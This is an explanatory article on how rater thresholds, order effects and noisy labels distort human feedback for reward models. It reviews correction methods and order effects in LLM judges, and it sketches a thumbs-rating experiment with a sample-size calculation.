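Showing people the scores is a proof of concept, because a developer who already knew the true reward wouldn't need their feedback. Teaching people a rule is more practical, but it didn't always improve the learned reward. When both rules were taught and tested in the same game, people taught partial return made choices that fitted that rule better but produced worse reward functions than the control group's choices. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering rewards from partial returns. Teaching regret failed to carry over to a new game, and they suspect this was because calculating it tired people out.

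Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider expected outcomes, but it significantly shifted their choices towards regret. All the results for teaching and wording are tentative because each group had about ten people.

One objection is that such training shapes preferences instead of measuring them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express a preference, not the underlying reward. This is easy to defend in the game, because the researchers set the reward and could check whether the learned one matched it. An answer about spreadsheets has no known true value to check against. Telling raters to ignore recent answers might remove an order effect, but telling them to approve anything that works would replace their standard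 with the company's.

That replacement is legitimate if annotators are supposed to extend the designers' judgment, but not if they are supposed to represent users. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who analyse human feedback as both a survey and a form of content moderation, conclude that companies disclose too little about it for outsiders to evaluate the resulting systems properly. Publishing the annotators' training materials and the exact question they were asked would at least let others see which standard they had learned.

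### Estimating the threshold

The simplest modelling remedy is an intercept, a number that the reward model estimates for each rater and subtracts from the score. In the earlier example, only demanding raters judged answer A and only lenient raters judged answer B, so A, the better answer, got 40% thumbs-up and B got 65%. Suppose both groups also rated a third answer, which got 27% thumbs-up from the demanding raters and 73% from the lenient ones. The two groups then differ by 2.0 in log-odds. Adding this difference to the apparent gap of −1.0 between A and B gives the correct gap of +1.0.

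Without the shared answer, the correction would be impossible, because a low rating could come from either a strict rater or a bad answer. Confusing the two is a greater risk with an intercept for each session. If annotators rate all of a new model's answers in new sessions, the session intercepts can absorb the model's improvement. Similarly, intercepts for types of use can hide whether the chatbot is better at poems than at code, which is a problem if a developer wants to know. In product data, many users leave only one rating, which is far too little to estimate a personal threshold.

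An intercept also assumes that the threshold stays put within a session. To capture movement from one item to the next, a developer could give the reward model the recent history, h, during training:

P(thumbs-up) = σ(q(x, y) − τ(h))

When the reward model later scores new answers, the developer sets h to the same standard history for all of them, such as a run of average answers. This works only if the training data contain similar answers rated after different histories. If annotators always saw the new model's answers after strong ones, the reward model has no data on how they would have rated those answers after weak ones. Showing answers in random order provides this variation and also reduces the need for the correction.

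In a conversation, earlier turns also determine what the user wants, so a developer can't simply replace them. A request like "Make it shorter" can't be answered well without the text it refers to. This problem matters less if the developer only ranks candidate replies to the same message, as Meta did with predicted thumbs-up.

Both remedies estimate the shift from data. Wang and Pananjady's correction for sequential scores instead assumes a formula for the shift, and KTO does not correct for it.

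### Why corrections for random flips fail

Many training methods treat bad labels as random flips. If a share p of people prefer answer A and each label has a probability ε of being reversed, the recorded share is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p = 70% and ε = 20%, 62% of the labels favour A. The majority is still right, and a developer who knows ε can recover the 70%. Now suppose that the average flip rate is still 20%, but that all the flips occur in a third of the pairs, where the rate is 60%:

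| | True preference for A | Recorded | After correcting for 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs without flips | 70% | 70% | 83% |
| Pairs with 60% flips | 70% | 46% | 43% |

The correction exaggerates the preference where the labels were accurate and slightly increases the error where they weren't. More data would make the developer more confident in these estimates without correcting them.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, developed a version of DPO that estimates, for each pair, the probability that its label was flipped. It uses a logistic regression on the answers' length, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the gap between the model's rewards for the two answers. A pair with an estimated flip probability of 50% has no influence on training. Above 50%, the method can reverse the label.

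The researchers tested the new loss by flipping labels in existing datasets according to features of the answers. With 40% of the labels flipped, a small Pythia model trained with the new loss picked the better answer 70.8% of the time on one dataset, compared with 54.1% for the best competing method and 51.9% for ordinary DPO. Guessing would give 50%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the new loss reached 78.9% and the best competing method 66.6%.

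These conditions favoured the method. The researchers simulated the flips with the same type of formula that the method uses to detect them, although they made the task harder by giving the method only the answers' length. Before adding the flips, they also removed pairs of similar quality, which a small shift in judgment would affect most. None of the features describes the rater, the session or the preceding items, so the method cannot detect whether a label changed because of what the annotator had just seen.

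The formula above also doesn't suit thumbs ratings, because it flips labels in both directions at the same rate. A higher threshold turns some thumbs-up into thumbs-down but rarely does the reverse. If an answer would normally get 50% thumbs-up, the formula gives 50% for every value of ε, so it can't represent a drop to 40%. A correction for thumbs ratings would need separate flip rates for the two labels.

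### Giving less weight to biased choices

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the human labels but reduce the influence of suspicious ones. They add a parameter β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Researchers call β the rationality parameter and usually set it to the same value for every label. Here, an AI judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and β becomes

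β = σ(k(θ − D))

The settings θ and k determine where β starts to fall and how steeply. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The judge assesses the chosen answer as well as the question, so someone who avoids a mistake that most people make keeps full influence.

The main test used a dataset of about 29,000 questions designed to expose 29 biases. The researchers simulated annotators who usually chose the biased answer, trained a reward model on their choices and used it to train Mistral-7B. Before this training, the model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. Afterwards the results were:

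| Biased labels for each correct one | Fixed β | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The collapse to 1.8% is to be expected, because no single β can make the correct answer win if three labels out of four favour the biased one. With the judge, the correct answer wins if the biased labels' β is less than a third of the correct label's. The gain therefore comes almost entirely from the judge's ability to recognise the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it identified less than 55% of the time.

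Such a judge would probably miss reference dependence because it is given only the prompt, the answers and the choice. A plain spreadsheet formula, for example, doesn't show that the rater had just read five excellent ones. A developer could also give the judge the rater's previous items, but the judge would then need an estimate of how much those items affect the choice, which has not yet been measured.

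Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI model overrule people's stated preferences risks being paternalistic. They defend the practice by saying they intervene only where long-running psychological research shows that people choose less rationally. This defence suits probability questions that have a correct answer. It is weaker when users have come to expect more from chatbots, because their higher standards may be reasonable.

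### AI judges and their own order effects

A language model can judge each answer without any memory of the last one, so a developer might use one in place of people whose standards drift. But when developers put many items in one prompt or conversation, as they often do to save money, the model's judgment of each item depends on the others too.

*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* reported an early example of this distortion in language models in 2024. In its experiment, models scored documents for relevance to a search query, and the same moderately relevant documents came after either highly relevant or irrelevant ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored them lower after highly relevant documents, the same contrast effect that Scholer and colleagues had found in people. A larger Llama 2 did so only in the shortest batches and showed a slight opposite effect in the longest.

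Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, tried to reduce the effect by telling models to adopt a personality. Asking for high agreeableness helped two Llama 3 models in all eight set-ups but never helped GPT-3.5. The study counted how often the gap between the two conditions shrank but did not check whether the scores were accurate, and a judge that gave every document the same score would also have no gap.

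Temkit (2026) later tested yes-or-no verdicts in *AMEL*, asking 12 models whether code was ready for use, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each item came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions that had been answered mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier answers moved verdicts by about five percentage points on average, and five questions had as much effect as fifty. Verdicts shifted roughly twice as much on items that a model was unsure about as on the rest. The direction of the shift is less certain than its size, because Temkit describes a pull towards the earlier answers but reports a negative average, which the paper defines as a push away from them.

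Mixing items whose expected answer was "yes" with items whose expected answer was "no" did not solve the problem, because even a balanced conversation history made models more likely to say "no". Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item.

Starting a fresh conversation does not prevent the distortion if the prompt contains an old score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and listed a previous score, drawn at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. The share of texts scoring at least 4 fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1. In a follow-up on one model and task, neither a warning to disregard the old score nor step-by-step reasoning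 reduced the total effect.

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports the most informative test of judging items in batches. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 items per task, 25 to a prompt. Randomly regrouping the same items changed 11–22% of their decisions about whether comments were harmful or whether students' answers were correct. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models changed 6–15% of their decisions after regrouping. When the five smaller models gave reviews star ratings, a task where the right answer is usually clear, regrouping changed only 3–4% of decisions about whether a review was positive.

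Agreement with human labels barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Xie and Alanwar also explain why small influences matter for binary labels. In their model, if the threshold is at the median, context that accounts for 1% of the variation in underlying scores flips 4.5% of decisions.

They then tested shuffling with models as the judges. Judging each batch in nine orders and taking the majority verdict still left 52–60% of the flips between batches, partly because the other items in the batch stayed the same. The majority verdict over 15 random batches still differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8–18% of cases. Averaging removes the effects of a particular batch, but the result still reflects how the model judges items in a group, which can differ from how it judges them alone. One model flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it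 judged them one at a time and only 31% when it judged them in batches.

People may also rate an answer differently when it is one of 60 in a row than when they see it alone in daily use, and shuffling the answers would not remove that difference. A company can't make annotators forget earlier answers, but it can give an AI judge one ambiguous item per prompt, as Xie and Alanwar advise, and recover most of the added cost by reusing the processed instructions.

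None of the judges in these studies is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the effect sizes may be out of date. A judge with no order effects would still have its own threshold for a good rating, and if it learned that threshold from people's ratings, it may have learned their biases too. Its ratings also can't show whether users are satisfied, which is often the reason for collecting thumbs ratings.

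### An experiment with thumbs ratings

Researchers could measure the effect directly by using the 2024 study's design with human raters. They would have everyone rate the same target answers, chosen because they get a thumbs-up about half the time, and randomly assign raters to see either strong or weak answers before each target.

Suppose the targets get 50% thumbs-up after strong answers and 60% after weak ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of ratings needed in each group is

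n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

If each person rates one target, the experiment needs about 770 people. If each rates ten, it needs fewer people but more ratings, because ratings from the same person tend to be similar and so each adds less information. The standard adjustment multiplies the required number of ratings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of targets per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's ratings. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, each group needs about 730 ratings, or 74 people. With four strong or weak answers before each target, each person would rate 50 answers.

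Training reward models takes more data. With 2,000 targets and 400 people in each group, each target would get two ratings per group. The researchers could then train two reward models per group and compare how all four rank a separate set of answers. Models trained on the same group's ratings will disagree somewhat by chance, so only disagreement between groups beyond that level would count as an effect of the preceding answers.

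If the strong answers only raise the threshold for everything, the two groups' models should produce nearly the same ranking despite the ten-point gap in approval. A real difference in ranking would mean the preceding answers changed what people valued, for instance by making them care more about worked examples.

The researchers can also use the same ratings to test the more harmful case, in which the threshold depends on which model wrote the answer. Suppose half the targets come from model A and half from model B. The researchers would combine A's ratings from the group that saw strong answers with B's ratings from the group that saw weak ones, and train another reward model on the mixture. A ten-point shift lowers approval of A's answers by 0.41 in log-odds relative to B's. If A would get 55% approval and B 50% under equal conditions, A's true lead is only 0.20, so the new reward model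 should wrongly favour B.

One test would have some raters read the preceding answers without rating them. If the shift disappears for these raters, it probably comes from raters' own previous labels, as in the gambler's fallacy. If it remains, contrast with the answers themselves, or assimilation to them, is a more likely cause. Asking raters how good they expect the next answer to be would show whether their expectations also changed.

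Finally, the mixed data would fairly test the modelling remedies, because the unmixed ratings show how A and B compare under equal conditions. Researchers could add rater intercepts, the preceding answers or an AI judge's weights, and see which restores A's lead.
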